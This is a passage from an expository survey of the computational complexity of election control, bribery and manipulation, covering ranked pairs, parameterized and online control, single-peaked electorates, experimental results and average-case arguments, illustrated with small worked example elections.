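The entries for ranked pairs need a different qualification, because this rule takes pairwise victories in order of margin and the result can depend on which of two equal margins comes first. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by one vote. The rule elects x if it takes x's victory over y first and then y's over z, but it elects z if it takes z's victory over x first and then x's over y.

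Nicolaus Tideman's original version of ranked pairs elects every candidate who can win under some way of breaking such ties. Brill and Fischer proved in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* (2012) that computing these winners is NP-complete, so the original version fails the requirement that winners be quick to compute. Parkes and Xia's results are for a version that breaks ties in a fixed order, which makes the winner easy to find but can favour some candidates because of their names.

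### Why more resistances do not make a better rule

One rough way to compare voting rules is to count the attacks they resist. The next table gives the number of control attacks each rule resists, excluding bribery, and how many of those involve adding or deleting voters.

| Rule | Resistances among all 22 types | Among CCAV, DCAV, CCDV and DCDV |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback, normalized range voting | 20 | 2 |
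| SP-AV | 19 | 2 |
| Bucklin | at least 19 | 2 |
| Plurality | 16 | 0 |
| Copeland, tie value strictly between 0 and 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Schulze | at least 15 | 4 |
| Approval | 4 | 2 |

Plurality resists more of the 22 control types than Copeland does, although it is vulnerable to every attack in the first table and Copeland resists them all. Plurality's total is higher because 14 of the 22 types concern the candidate list, so the totals are of little use to someone worried about turnout drives or voter suppression.

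Approval voting comes last partly because the ranking counts resistance, which means an attack is hard to compute, but not immunity, which means it is impossible. Approval voting is immune to nine of the attacks on the candidate list and gets no credit for them, although fallback voting gets credit for resisting the same nine.

Some of the 22 types are also the same problem. Suppose the chair splits the candidates into two groups to stop Ada from winning. In one type, one group holds a preliminary round and its winner faces everyone in the other group. In another, both groups hold preliminary rounds and the two winners meet. If a tied preliminary round sends nobody through, the chair can succeed in either type exactly when some group of candidates includes Ada but does not have her as its only winner. The chair can have that group hold a preliminary round, which eliminates her. If no such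 group exists, Ada is the only winner of every round she enters, however the candidates are split.

In *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) count 44 standard types of control because they treat the two winner models separately. Earlier work had found seven pairs that coincide under every voting rule. Chavrimootoo and colleagues found 64 further coincidences under seven particular rules, including Copeland, Schulze, ranked pairs, fallback and Bucklin. Adding up the types of control that a rule resists can therefore count one property several times.

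Counting combined attacks further inflates the number of attacks a rule resists. A chair might add candidates, delete candidates, add voters, delete voters and bribe voters, which gives 31 possible combinations, including each attack on its own. A rule that resists one of these attacks also resists every combination that includes it, because the limits on the other attacks can be zero. Ranked pairs resists all 31, whether the goal is constructive or destructive. These extra resistances don't show that an election is safer, because each larger combination gives the attacker more power.

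Studying each attack separately can also miss attacks that work only in combination. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* gives an example under approval voting in which candidate p has 50 approvals and candidate c has 100. Adding a third candidate with 100 approvals does not make p win, and neither does splitting the original two candidates into groups. But if the chair adds the third candidate and puts that candidate and c in a preliminary round, they tie and are both eliminated, so p wins.

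Bribing voters to stop a candidate from winning is NP-hard under both Schulze and ranked pairs, but the rules differ when the briber can pay only a small fixed number of voters. The problem then becomes easy under Schulze, while under ranked pairs, with some fixed tie-breaking orders, it is hard even for a single bribe. Parkes and Xia saw the broader resistance of ranked pairs as a reason to consider using it in practice. In reply, *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) calls the resistances of both rules "quite fragile" and proves that all the bribery, control and manipulation problems that Parkes and Xia had shown to be hard for ranked pairs have fast algorithms when there are few candidates.

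## Harder and finer complexity classes

We cannot tell from NP-completeness alone which feature of an election makes an attack hard to compute. Under Schulze and ranked pairs, for example, an attack can be NP-hard in general and still have fast algorithms for elections with few candidates, because the hardness proofs use many candidates. Some attacks also appear to be harder than any problem in NP, such as those where the chair must act before all the votes are known.

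### Measuring one feature at a time

Parameterized complexity measures running time in terms of two numbers, the input size n and a chosen parameter k, such as the number of candidates or the number of voters the chair may delete. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in f(k) times a polynomial in n. The function f may grow very fast, but the exponent of n must not depend on k. Trying every group of k voters takes about nᵏ steps, so it does not meet this condition. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, that is 10³⁰ steps, whereas an FPT algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n² steps needs about a billion.

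Many problems seem to have no FPT algorithm, and researchers sort them into classes called W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. A standard problem for W[1] is to find k points in a graph that are all joined to one another. A standard problem for W[2] is dominating set, where the task is to find k points such that every other point is joined to at least one of them. A problem is W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard if every problem in that class can be translated into it so that the new k depends only on the old one. Such a problem has no FPT algorithm unless the class equals FPT, which most researchers doubt.

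### Few candidates

With few candidates, many voters must share the same ranking, and the chair only needs to decide how many of each kind to delete. Suppose the chair wants Dan to tie for first under Borda in the election with nine voters, where he trails Ben by five points and Cleo by four. The voters have four different rankings, headed by Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan. Let a, b, c and d be the numbers of voters deleted from these four groups. The chair needs whole numbers, none of them negative, that satisfy these conditions:

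- a ≤ 3 and b, c, d ≤ 2, because the groups have no more voters than that
- a + b + c + d ≤ k, the limit on deletions
- a + b + c − d ≥ 5, so that Dan catches Ben
- 2a − b + 2c − 2d ≥ 4, so that Dan catches Cleo
- 3a − 2b − c − 3d ≥ −3, so that Ada does not pass Dan

The third condition requires at least five deletions. Deleting all of Ada's and Cleo's supporters takes exactly five and meets every condition.

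Conditions of this kind form an integer linear program. Four candidates have 24 possible rankings, so the program needs at most 24 variables, however many voters there are. In 1983 Hendrik Lenstra proved that integer programs with a fixed number of variables can be solved in polynomial time, so the problem is FPT in the number of candidates. Bribery needs one variable for each pair of rankings, to count the voters who switch from the first to the second, which makes 576 variables for four candidates.

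The method's running time is double-exponential in the number of candidates m, roughly 2 to the power 2ᵐ. The method also treats voters with the same ranking as interchangeable, which fails if their prices for swaps differ. *Multivariate Analyis of Swap Bribery* (2010) used integer programming to show that swap bribery is FPT in the number of candidates for many voting rules, but its algorithm works only if all swaps cost the same.

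In *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018) removed both drawbacks by giving each voter a separate block of variables. A block records where the voter now ranks each candidate, which pairs the voter has swapped and whether the voter takes part. All the blocks have the same structure, and only a few constraints, such as those on the candidates' total scores, connect them. Programs of this form are called n-fold integer programs, and an algorithm can solve them in time exponential in the block size but only polynomial in the number of blocks.

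The result covers adding and deleting voters, bribery at a price per voter, and swap and shift bribery, all with individual prices. It applies to many voting rules, including the usual scoring rules, Copeland, maximin, Bucklin and fallback. For scoring rules with m candidates and n voters, the running time is at most 2^(O(m⁶ log m)) · n³. This bound grows more slowly than the older one but, ignoring the unstated constants, is smaller only from about 33 candidates. For elections of ordinary size, the more important advance is that voters can have their own prices.

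### Few voters to add, delete or bribe

A campaign with a small budget may face many candidates but be able to influence only a few voters. The earlier proof that approval voting resists deletion also covers this case if the sets may have any size. Each point of a graph with n points becomes both a candidate and a voter, and the voter approves of that point and every point joined to it. As in the earlier proof, another n voters approve of p and bring every candidate to n approvals, so the chair must delete voters who between them approve of every point. The deleted voters' points then form a dominating set. The limit on deletions is the size of the dominating set sought, so the problem is W[2]-hard in the number of deleted voters.

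Control is similarly hard under several other rules. *Parameterized Control Complexity in Fallback Voting* (2010) proves that CCAV and CCDV are W[2]-hard under fallback, and *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* proves the same for Schulze. Voter control under maximin is W[1]-hard. Swap bribery under k-approval is also unlikely to be FPT in the budget, even when k is fixed and the prices are severely restricted.

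Control by adding or deleting voters is W[1]-hard for Condorcet voting. Adding voters remains W[1]-hard even if k counts the registered voters as well as those added, so a small final electorate does not make the problem easy. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) uses these results for the amendment procedure, in which proposals are compared in a fixed order and the winner of each contest faces the next proposal. To win, the first proposal has to beat all the others, as a Condorcet winner does. The last proposal has to beat only the winner of the earlier contests, but Yang shows that adding or deleting voters to make it win is W[2]-hard.

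Despite these results, a chair who can delete only one or two voters can quickly find out whether doing so would work, because a computer can try every choice. The exponent of n in the running time of this search grows with the number of voters the chair may delete, and W-hardness means that, under the usual assumptions, no algorithm can keep the exponent fixed.

The proofs also depend on ballots that affect many rivals. Under 3-approval, CCDV is NP-complete, but it is FPT in the number of deletions because each deleted ballot lowers the scores of at most three rivals. If the limit is ten deletions and more than 30 rivals are ahead of p, the chair cannot succeed. If at most 30 are ahead, voters who do not approve of p are interchangeable when they approve of the same rivals in that group. The number of combinations to try then depends on the deletion limit, not on the number of voters.

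### Rules whose winners are hard to find

Under most of the rules discussed so far, a successful attack is easy to check by recounting the votes, but this is not true of Dodgson's, Young's and Kemeny's rules. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates in the voters' rankings to beat every rival. Young's rule elects the candidate who can beat or tie every rival after the fewest voters are deleted. Kemeny's rule finds the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters and elects the candidate at the top.

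Finding the winner under each of these rules is complete for the class parallel access to NP. An algorithm in this class runs in polynomial time and may submit a list of NP questions to an imaginary solver, but must submit them all at once. For Dodgson's rule, the list could ask, for each candidate and each number s, whether s swaps are enough to make that candidate the Condorcet winner. The answers give every candidate's score and therefore the winner. Faliszewski and colleagues note that the class stays the same if the algorithm can ask its questions one after another but can ask only logarithmically many.

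Control is at least as hard as finding the winner, as *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control* shows for adding and deleting voters under all three rules. In *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems*, Fitzsimmons, Hoover and colleagues (2018) proved that control is often harder than finding the winner. Suppose a chair adds voters under Kemeny's rule to make candidate p win. The chair succeeds if, for some set of added voters, there is a ranking with p on top and no other ranking has fewer disagreements with the votes. A list of the added voters is not enough to check this quickly, because a ranking without p on top might have fewer disagreements.

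Problems of the form "there is an x such that for all y" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP. Each further level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". Equivalently, a second-level problem can be solved by an algorithm that guesses the attack and then uses an NP solver to check that it works.

Fitzsimmons and colleagues proved that CCAV and CCDV are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy under Young's rule. They also proved completeness for adding or deleting candidates under Dodgson's rule and for adding candidates under Kemeny's. For adding voters under Kemeny's rule, their proof works only if voters may leave some candidates unranked. The construction needs two voters to represent each arrow in a graph with complete rankings, but only one with incomplete rankings. Fitzsimmons and colleagues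 conjecture that all the standard control problems under the three rules are complete for the second level.

This hardness also depends on having many candidates. Knop and colleagues gave an algorithm for control and bribery under Kemeny's rule that is FPT in the number of candidates, although its running-time bound is much larger than for the other rules.

### Attacks while voting is under way

*The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) introduces online control with the example of a college faculty whose members hand their ballots one by one to a dean, who reads each ballot and can pocket a few. She knows who has yet to vote but not how they will vote, and she cannot go back to a ballot she has already passed on. The question is whether the chair, here the dean, can act on the current voter in a way that guarantees success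 whatever the later voters do, provided that the chair also plays well from then on.

The problem resembles a game between the chair and the remaining voters. The chair must have an action now such that for every possible next vote there is a suitable next action, and so on until the last voter. The number of alternations between "there is" and "for every" can grow with the number of voters, so the problem may lie above every fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the rule's winners are easy to compute, the problem belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

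Hemaspaandra and colleagues constructed a voting rule under which online control is PSPACE-complete with only two candidates. One candidate's name encodes a logical formula, and everyone wins if the formula is true and nobody wins if it is false. The voters arrive in groups of three. In each group, the chair has to delete one of the first two voters, which sets one variable in the formula, and the third voter's ranking sets the next variable. The chair can guarantee success exactly when the chair can make the formula true however the third voters rank the candidates.

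If the number of voters the chair may add or delete is fixed in advance, the problem drops to co-NP. For example, if the chair cannot delete any voters, a single list of future votes that defeats the chair's favourite shows that success is not guaranteed.

Under plurality, online control by adding or deleting voters can be solved in polynomial time. Suppose Ben has six votes, Ada four and Cleo one, and the dean, who can still delete two ballots, wants Ben to win or tie. The current voter supports Cleo, and four others have yet to vote. If the dean deletes Cleo's ballot, the last four might all vote for Ada, who would finish with seven votes even after the dean deleted one more. If the dean keeps the ballot, she can hold Ada to six. In general, she should delete a ballot only if it supports one of the currently strongest rivals. To check whether she can guarantee success, she can assume that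 all remaining voters will vote for the strongest rival.

*The Complexity of Online Bribery in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2019) studies a briber who sees each ballot just before the voter casts it and can pay to replace it. The briber knows the order of the voters and their prices and weights in advance. This problem can also be PSPACE-complete. If the briber can make at most k bribes, it can be complete for the "for all" version of level 2k + 1 of the polynomial hierarchy. A fixed limit lowers the complexity much less here than in online control, because a briber must choose a whole new ballot, while a chair only decides whether a voter takes part.

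Under both plurality and approval voting, online bribery is NP-complete if voters have both weights and prices, and takes polynomial time otherwise. Ordinary approval bribery is NP-complete even without weights or prices, so not knowing the votes can make the computation easier, though it makes success much harder to guarantee. The ordinary briber has to find a good combination among many different ballots, whereas the online briber has to assume the worst case, in which all later voters approve of every rival and not of p, so there is no such combination to find. Under veto, weighted online bribery is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard with only three candidates.

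### A chair against manipulators

A chair may also face manipulators, voters who have not yet decided how to vote and want to defeat the chair's plan. Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2020), in *Control in the presence of manipulators*, show that the complexity depends on who moves first. If the chair does, a single attack must work against all ballots the manipulators might cast. If the manipulators do, the chair can choose the attack after seeing their ballots, but must have one that works in every case. Both problems lie at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and for some rules with easily computed winners they are complete for that level.

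A chair who moves first and deletes voters has an easier problem. Under a rule that treats all voters alike, deleting a manipulator is at least as good as deleting a voter whose ballot is known, because the manipulator could have cast that ballot. The chair should therefore delete manipulators first. If the chair reaches the deletion limit and some manipulators remain, the chair only has to check that p wins however they vote, which is a co-NP question. If the chair can delete them all, the problem becomes ordinary voter deletion, which is in NP.

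Fitzsimmons and colleagues found that these contests are much easier under plurality, approval and Condorcet voting than the general bounds suggest, and that some can be solved in polynomial time. In one case under Borda, however, hostile manipulators make control harder unless NP equals co-NP.

### Ballots known only in part

A campaign often knows something about a voter but not their whole ranking. Reger's *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information* examines nine models of such knowledge. In one, the chair knows only the top part of each ranking. In another, the chair knows how each voter ranks some candidates but not where the others belong. An attack counts as successful only if p wins or ties no matter how the missing parts are filled in.

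The table gives the number of models, out of nine, in which a problem that is easy with full information becomes NP-complete. The column on adding voters covers incomplete knowledge of the unregistered voters.

| Rule | Adding voters | Deleting voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 6 |
| 2-approval | 4 | 6 |
| 3-approval | 5 | NP-complete with full information |
| Veto, 2-veto | 0 | 0 |
| 3-veto | NP-complete with full information | 0 |

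Incomplete knowledge of only the registered voters does not change the complexity of control by adding voters. The chair counts only the approvals that p is sure to have, counts every approval that a rival might have, and then proceeds as usual.

Deleting voters under plurality becomes hard because a ballot the chair is unsure of could go to any of several rivals of p. If the chair knows only that a voter's favourite is candidate 1, 2 or 3, the chair must count a possible vote for each to be safe, so the ballot acts like an approval ballot with three names. Suppose the puzzle has the sets 123, 456, 789 and 147, with one such voter for each set, and enough other voters that p has four sure votes and candidates 1 to 9 could each get as many as five. With three deletions, the chair can guarantee p at least a tie only by deleting the voters for 123, 456 and 789. Ballots like these don't arise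 when the chair knows the top of each ranking, because each voter's favourite is then either known or could be anyone.

Under k-veto, uncertainty has the opposite effect. The chair can rely only on vetoes that are certain to go against a rival, so an incomplete ballot counts against fewer rivals than a complete one. The easy cases of k-veto therefore stay easy in all nine models.

### Finding an attack that is known to exist

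All these results concern yes-or-no questions, but an attacker needs to know which voters to delete or what ballots to buy. For adding and deleting voters, a fast way to answer the yes-or-no question is enough to find the attack quickly. A chair who may delete up to k voters can go through the voters one at a time and ask whether control would still be possible after deleting that voter, with a limit of k − 1. If the answer is yes, the chair deletes the voter and continues with the lower limit. A chair who adds voters can do the same by moving them to the registered list. *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton, 2012) proves that this works for every voting rule.

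When the attacker has to write a new ballot, a fast way to decide whether a successful attack exists does not always give a known fast way to find one. For example, a voting rule could treat the candidates' names as encoding a large number and make every candidate win if at least one ballot encodes that number's prime factors, and no candidate win otherwise. A briber who can pay one voter can always succeed, since every such number has prime factors. But finding the bribe means factoring the number, and no published algorithm does that in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

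Hemaspaandra and colleagues construct voting rules under which it is easy to decide whether a bribery or manipulation attack can succeed but hard to find a successful one. Their proof assumes that some problem in both NP and co-NP lies outside P, which is true if factoring is hard. In nearly all published work on elections, the algorithm that shows that an attack is easy also produces the attack.

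## Whether worst-case hardness protects an election

An NP-hardness proof shows that an attack is hard to compute in some elections, usually ones constructed from a problem such as Exact Cover by 3-Sets (X3C). Whether this would stop a real chair or briber depends on how closely real elections resemble those constructions and whether the attacker needs a method that always works.

### Voters along a line

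The hardness proofs for approval voting need ballots that combine candidates in arbitrary ways. In the puzzle with the sets 123, 456, 789 and 147, one voter approves of 1, 4 and 7 but of nobody in between. This ballot would be strange if the numbers were the candidates' positions on taxation, from left to right. Votes are single-peaked if the candidates can be put in one left-to-right order such that every voter's support falls on each side of their favourite. An approval ballot fits the order if the approved candidates form an unbroken block.

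The economist Duncan Black introduced this model in 1948, and it became standard in political science. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) proved that approval voting is vulnerable to both CCAV and CCDV when votes are single-peaked. The puzzle becomes trivial if every set is a block of consecutive elements, because the set that covers element 1 must be 123, the next must be 456, and so on.

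Suppose that the candidates, from left to right, are Ada, Cleo, Ben, Dan and Eve, and that the chair wants Ben to win alone. Five unregistered voters approve of Ben:

- one approves of Ada, Cleo and Ben
- two approve of Cleo and Ben
- one approves of Cleo, Ben and Dan
- one approves of Ben, Dan and Eve

| Approvals | Ada | Cleo | Ben | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
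| After adding both voters for Cleo and Ben | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| After also adding the voter for Cleo, Ben and Dan | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The chair starts with Dan, the nearest rival to Ben's right who is level with him or ahead. Only voters whose blocks end before Dan help Ben gain on him. There are three of these and Ben needs two, so the chair adds the two whose blocks extend least far to the left. Eve is now level with Ben. Two of the remaining voters approve of Ben but not Eve. The chair adds the one whose block extends less far to the left, and Ben wins. If Ada were still level or ahead, the chair would repeat the procedure with left and right swapped. Adding any three voters that include the one who approves of Ada would have left her tied with Ben.

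The chair's choices are safe because every successful plan must include at least two voters whose blocks end before Dan. Choosing those whose blocks extend least far to the left gives the rivals on that side as few extra approvals as possible. Candidates between Ben and Dan may also gain approvals, but they started behind Ben and can't gain more than he does. To delete voters, the chair considers those whose blocks start to the right of Ben and include the nearest dangerous rival, and first deletes those whose blocks extend furthest to the right. The chair doesn't need to be given the ordering, because a fast algorithm can find one that fits all the ballots.

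Single-peaked votes also simplify pairwise contests. A voter who prefers somebody further right to Ben must also prefer Ben's right-hand neighbour to him, and the same holds on the left. Ben is therefore the Condorcet winner if he beats his two neighbours. No voter prefers both neighbours to Ben, so adding voters who prefer one neighbour to him helps him against the other. Suppose ten voters have a favourite to Ben's left, three have Ben as their favourite and six have a favourite to his right. Ben loses to his left-hand neighbour by 10 to 9. The chair can make him win by adding two voters whose favourites are to his right.

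Rothe and Schend (2013) report in their survey, *Challenges to complexity shields that are supposed to protect elections against manipulation*, that Felix Brandt and co-authors extended the easiness results to rules that elect exactly the candidates who beat or tie every rival, whenever such candidates exist. These rules include maximin, Llull and Young's rule. Under Young's rule, voter control is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy in general, so restricting elections to single-peaked votes removes a great deal of hardness.

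Single-peaked votes do not remove all of the hardness. Plurality bribery with weights and prices stays NP-complete because its hardness proof uses only two candidates, and any votes over two candidates are single-peaked. Weighted manipulation can also become easier when a candidate is added. Under 3-veto with single-peaked votes, it is NP-hard with five candidates but easy with four or six.

### Voters who break the pattern

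Real electorates include people who vote on something other than the main issue, such as a candidate's religion. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011), in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, call these voters mavericks. They proved that CCAV and CCDV remain easy under approval and Condorcet voting if the number of mavericks grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size. Approval bribery, which is also easy for single-peaked votes, remains easy under the same limit.

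To add voters, the algorithm tries every subset of the unregistered mavericks. It treats the chosen ones as registered, discards the others and runs the single-peaked method on the remaining voters. Twenty mavericks have about a million subsets, but 200 have more than 10⁶⁰. To delete voters, the algorithm tries deleting every subset of mavericks and marks the rest as undeletable.

Weighted manipulation under Borda with three candidates is easy when votes are single-peaked, but Faliszewski and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete once one maverick is allowed, meaning a voter whose preferences don't fit the single-peaked order.

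How much these results matter in practice depends on how often votes are nearly single-peaked. Nicholas Mattei looked for single-peaked votes in rankings drawn from Netflix film ratings and found them very rarely. Film ratings may be a poor guide to politics, where many researchers believe that electorates are close to single-peaked. But if even 1% of a large electorate are mavericks, there are far too many subsets of mavericks to try.

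A chair who adds voters can try to get around this by ignoring the mavericks among the unregistered voters. The result for approval and Condorcet voting limits only those mavericks and allows any number among the registered voters, so registered mavericks give no protection. The chair can quickly find the smallest successful plan that adds only non-mavericks, if one exists, though it may need more additions than the best plan overall.

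### Running the search on random elections

Rothe and Schend (2012), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, tested how often a simple program could find an attack. They generated 500 elections for each of the 36 combinations of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 voters with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 candidates. The chair could add or delete up to a third as many voters as had registered. When the chair could add voters, there were as many unregistered voters as registered ones.

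The votes came from two random models. Under impartial culture, every voter independently draws a ranking at random. Under two mainstreams, two random rankings represent the main camps. Each voter has a one-in-three chance of holding the first, a one-in-three chance of holding the second, and otherwise draws a ranking at random.

The program first ran quick checks for signs that control was impossible, such as a rival who would reach a majority at an earlier depth whatever the chair did. It then sorted the voters by how highly they ranked the chair's favourite and tried sets of voters, starting with the most promising. It stopped after ten minutes if it had found no answer. The table gives the results for Bucklin, which is resistant to both attacks, as percentages of the 18,000 elections in each row.

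| Attack and vote model | Attack found | Attack impossible | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAV, impartial culture | 49 | 40 | 11 |
| CCAV, two mainstreams | 13 | 80 | 6 |
| CCDV, impartial culture | 50 | 38 | 11 |
| CCDV, two mainstreams | 14 | 79 | 7 |

The program settled about nine elections in ten, even though both problems are NP-hard. Results were similar for fallback voting, where the program timed out on 12% to 16% of elections. Rothe and Schend conclude that control is often feasible in practice.

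This conclusion depends heavily on the design of the experiment. With 128 voters and four candidates under impartial culture, the program found an attack in 497 of 500 elections, both for adding and for deleting voters. But random votes leave the candidates only about ten votes apart, and the chair could add or delete 42 voters, so the chair hardly needed to search. The hard cases are those where the budget is barely enough or just too small, and the experiment was not designed to find them.

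The program was also poor at proving that an attack was impossible. It did so in only seven of the 12,000 impartial-culture elections with 64 or 128 voters, and in the rest it either found an attack or ran out of time. It ruled out attacks in many large two-mainstream elections, but those answers must have come from the quick checks, because with 128 voters there are more than 10³³ sets, far too many to try in ten minutes.

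Results for other attacks show that the difficulty of a hardness proof may be a poor guide to how hard an attack is in typical elections. The proofs for splitting voters into two groups to stop a candidate from winning are among the most intricate for fallback voting. Yet under impartial culture, when all winners of the preliminary rounds advance, the program found such attacks in 37% to 100% of elections, depending on their size, and only 6% timed out. Rothe and Schend suggest that the elaborate elections in those proofs are unlikely to arise at random. By contrast, adding candidates to make someone win under plurality succeeded in at most 20% of elections at any size, and about half of the impartial-culture elections timed out.

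In earlier experiments on manipulation, Toby Walsh studied weighted veto elections with three candidates in which all the honest voters veto the manipulators' favourite, and the manipulators have twice the honest voters' total weight. As in the veto example above, the manipulators must split their weight exactly in half. These elections were hard for his program, but adding one voter with a random veto made them easy in practice.

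Walsh also used real ballots from a vote on a NASA spacecraft's trajectory and from a university hiring committee. His program quickly determined whether a single manipulator could change the result under STV in elections with up to 128 candidates and voters. The exact margins of real instant-runoff elections, described earlier, were also calculated quickly, which suggests that bribery problems can be solved quickly in practice too.

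### Settling for a larger attack

An attacker who can recruit a few extra voters may not need to find the minimum number of manipulators. For Borda, it is NP-complete to decide whether even two manipulators can make their candidate win. Yet Michael Zuckerman and co-authors proved that a greedy algorithm needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. Each manipulator ranks the favourite first, then the other candidates in increasing order of their current scores. Under maximin, by contrast, no fast algorithm can guarantee fewer than one and a half times the minimum number of manipulators unless P equals NP.

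The approximation results described earlier for approval and Condorcet voting come from Bui and colleagues' wider study of control. The table adds their results for other attacks and earlier results by Eric Brelsford. All the limits except the fourth-root bound are proved assuming that P and NP differ.

| Rule | Attack | Best guarantee for a fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | CCAV, CCDV | within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is the best possible |
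| Condorcet | CCAV, CCDV | none |
| Plurality | Deleting candidates to make someone win | within a factor of about m, the number of candidates, and probably no better than the fourth root of m |
| Plurality | Deleting candidates to stop someone from winning | none |
| Plurality | Adding candidates, for either goal | none |
| All three | Splitting candidates or voters, wherever this is NP-complete | none |

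For plurality, the algorithm achieves the guarantee of m by deleting every candidate except the favourite. The fourth-root bound depends on a conjecture about how hard it is to detect unusually dense parts of certain networks. Its proof uses minimum k-union, the problem of choosing k sets that together contain as few elements as possible. Each element becomes a candidate, and each set becomes a voter who ranks that set's elements first and p next. Further votes ensure that p needs k of these voters. p gains one of them only if the chair deletes every candidate in that voter's set, so the chair deletes the fewest candidates by choosing k sets that overlap as much as possible.

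Approximation does not help with splitting, because any split that makes the favourite win is a complete solution, so an algorithm that found one whenever it existed would solve the original problem.

A result that rules out approximation is also a worst-case result, so the lack of any guarantee for Condorcet voting does not show that it is safe from a chair with voters to spare. It means that every fast algorithm fails on some elections, and the Condorcet elections in the proof are as contrived as those in the NP-hardness proofs. If the votes are single-peaked, a chair can find the smallest attack on Condorcet voting exactly.

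### What "usually easy" means

Some researchers have tried to prove that hard elections are rare. Their theorems, which mostly concern manipulation, depend heavily on how they define a typical election.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein defined junta distributions, which give hard elections a large share of the probability. They reasoned that a method that rarely fails on these distributions should rarely fail on realistic elections. They showed that a greedy algorithm for weighted manipulation under many scoring rules passes this test. Gábor Erdélyi and co-authors replied that the three basic conditions in the definition are too weak, since even SAT, the standard example of a hard problem in NP, can be encoded to pass a test based on them. The reply does not refute the theorem, because the full definition has two more conditions specific to manipulation, but it weakens the inference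 from juntas to typical elections.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that manipulation is easy whenever the rule responds sensibly to a candidate's rising in the rankings and exactly two candidates could win, depending on how the manipulators vote. The manipulators then need only try, for each pair of candidates, a ballot with one at the top and the other at the bottom. In simulations with three to five candidates, most manipulable elections under most rules met both conditions, but STV with five candidates was an exception.

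A further group of theorems strengthens the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by asking how often a voter can gain from lying. Ehud Friedgut and co-authors began this work, and Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz gave the most general version. Suppose that n voters draw their rankings of m candidates uniformly at random, and that a rule differs from every dictatorship on at least a fraction ε of elections. (The theorem also has to exclude rules under which only two candidates can win.) Then the probability that some voter can profitably lie is at least

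ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶).

This lower bound shrinks only polynomially as the election grows, so theorists count it as non-negligible, but with 100 voters and three candidates it is less than 10⁻²⁵⁰. The true probability may be much higher, but the theorem does not show this. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that the original result only rules out the probability approaching zero very quickly, so it could still approach zero more slowly.

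A theorem by Lirong Xia and Conitzer is more informative about large elections. It covers most of the common rules and assumes that the honest voters' rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, coalitions much smaller than the square root of the number of voters rarely have any influence, while much larger ones can almost always make any candidate win. With a million voters, the difficulty of computing a manipulation therefore matters only for coalitions of about 1,000, since other coalitions can usually predict from their size alone whether they will succeed.

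Defenders of complexity have replied that a method that usually gives the right answer need not be fast on average. Suppose a heuristic is wrong in one of every 10,000 elections with 100 voters, and somebody has to settle those cases by trying every set of voters. Each such case takes about 10³⁰ steps, so the average over all elections is still about 10²⁶. Rothe and Schend explain that such heuristics therefore do not show that a problem is solvable in average-case polynomial time. There may also be no way to tell which answers are wrong.

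The distinction is correct, but it offers election organisers little reassurance, because a chair does not have to solve the control problem for every election. If a heuristic proposes a set of voters to delete, the chair can recount the votes without them and act only if the chair's preferred candidate wins. If the heuristic misses a possible attack, the chair loses only that opportunity.

A stronger defence would be a proof that attacks are hard in most elections that matter. Faliszewski and colleagues call this a long-term and difficult goal, which nobody has shown to be impossible. The best general result so far is much weaker. Unless P equals NP, no fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem can be right on all but a polynomial number of inputs of each length. Since the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length, the theorem still allows a heuristic that fails on only a tiny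 share of them.

### Knowing every vote

Nearly all of these results assume that the attacker knows how everyone will vote. This strengthens the hardness results, as explained at the start, but weakens the easiness results. The algorithm for single-peaked approval ballots takes as input where each voter's block begins and ends, and the program in the experiments took complete rankings.

Some problems that are easy with full information, such as deleting voters under plurality, become NP-hard when information is incomplete, but only for a chair who insists on certainty. Most campaigns would accept a good chance of success, and neither the hardness proofs nor the algorithms apply directly to that problem.

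A chair can often make up for missing information by adding more voters. In the plurality election where Ada has 50 votes, Cleo 47, Ben 44 and Dan 20, a chair who knows every vote must add seven of Ben's supporters to make him the sole winner. Suppose the chair can only identify people who each have an independent 80% chance of voting for Ben and would otherwise vote for Ada. If the chair adds 20 of them, Ben wins if at least 14 vote for him, which happens about 91% of the time. The chair needs nearly three times as many people, but the calculation is no harder.

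Uncertainty about the votes may well deter more attackers than computational complexity does. But a secret ballot hides votes equally well under plurality and Copeland, so this uncertainty is no reason to prefer a rule that resists control.

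## Committees and parliaments

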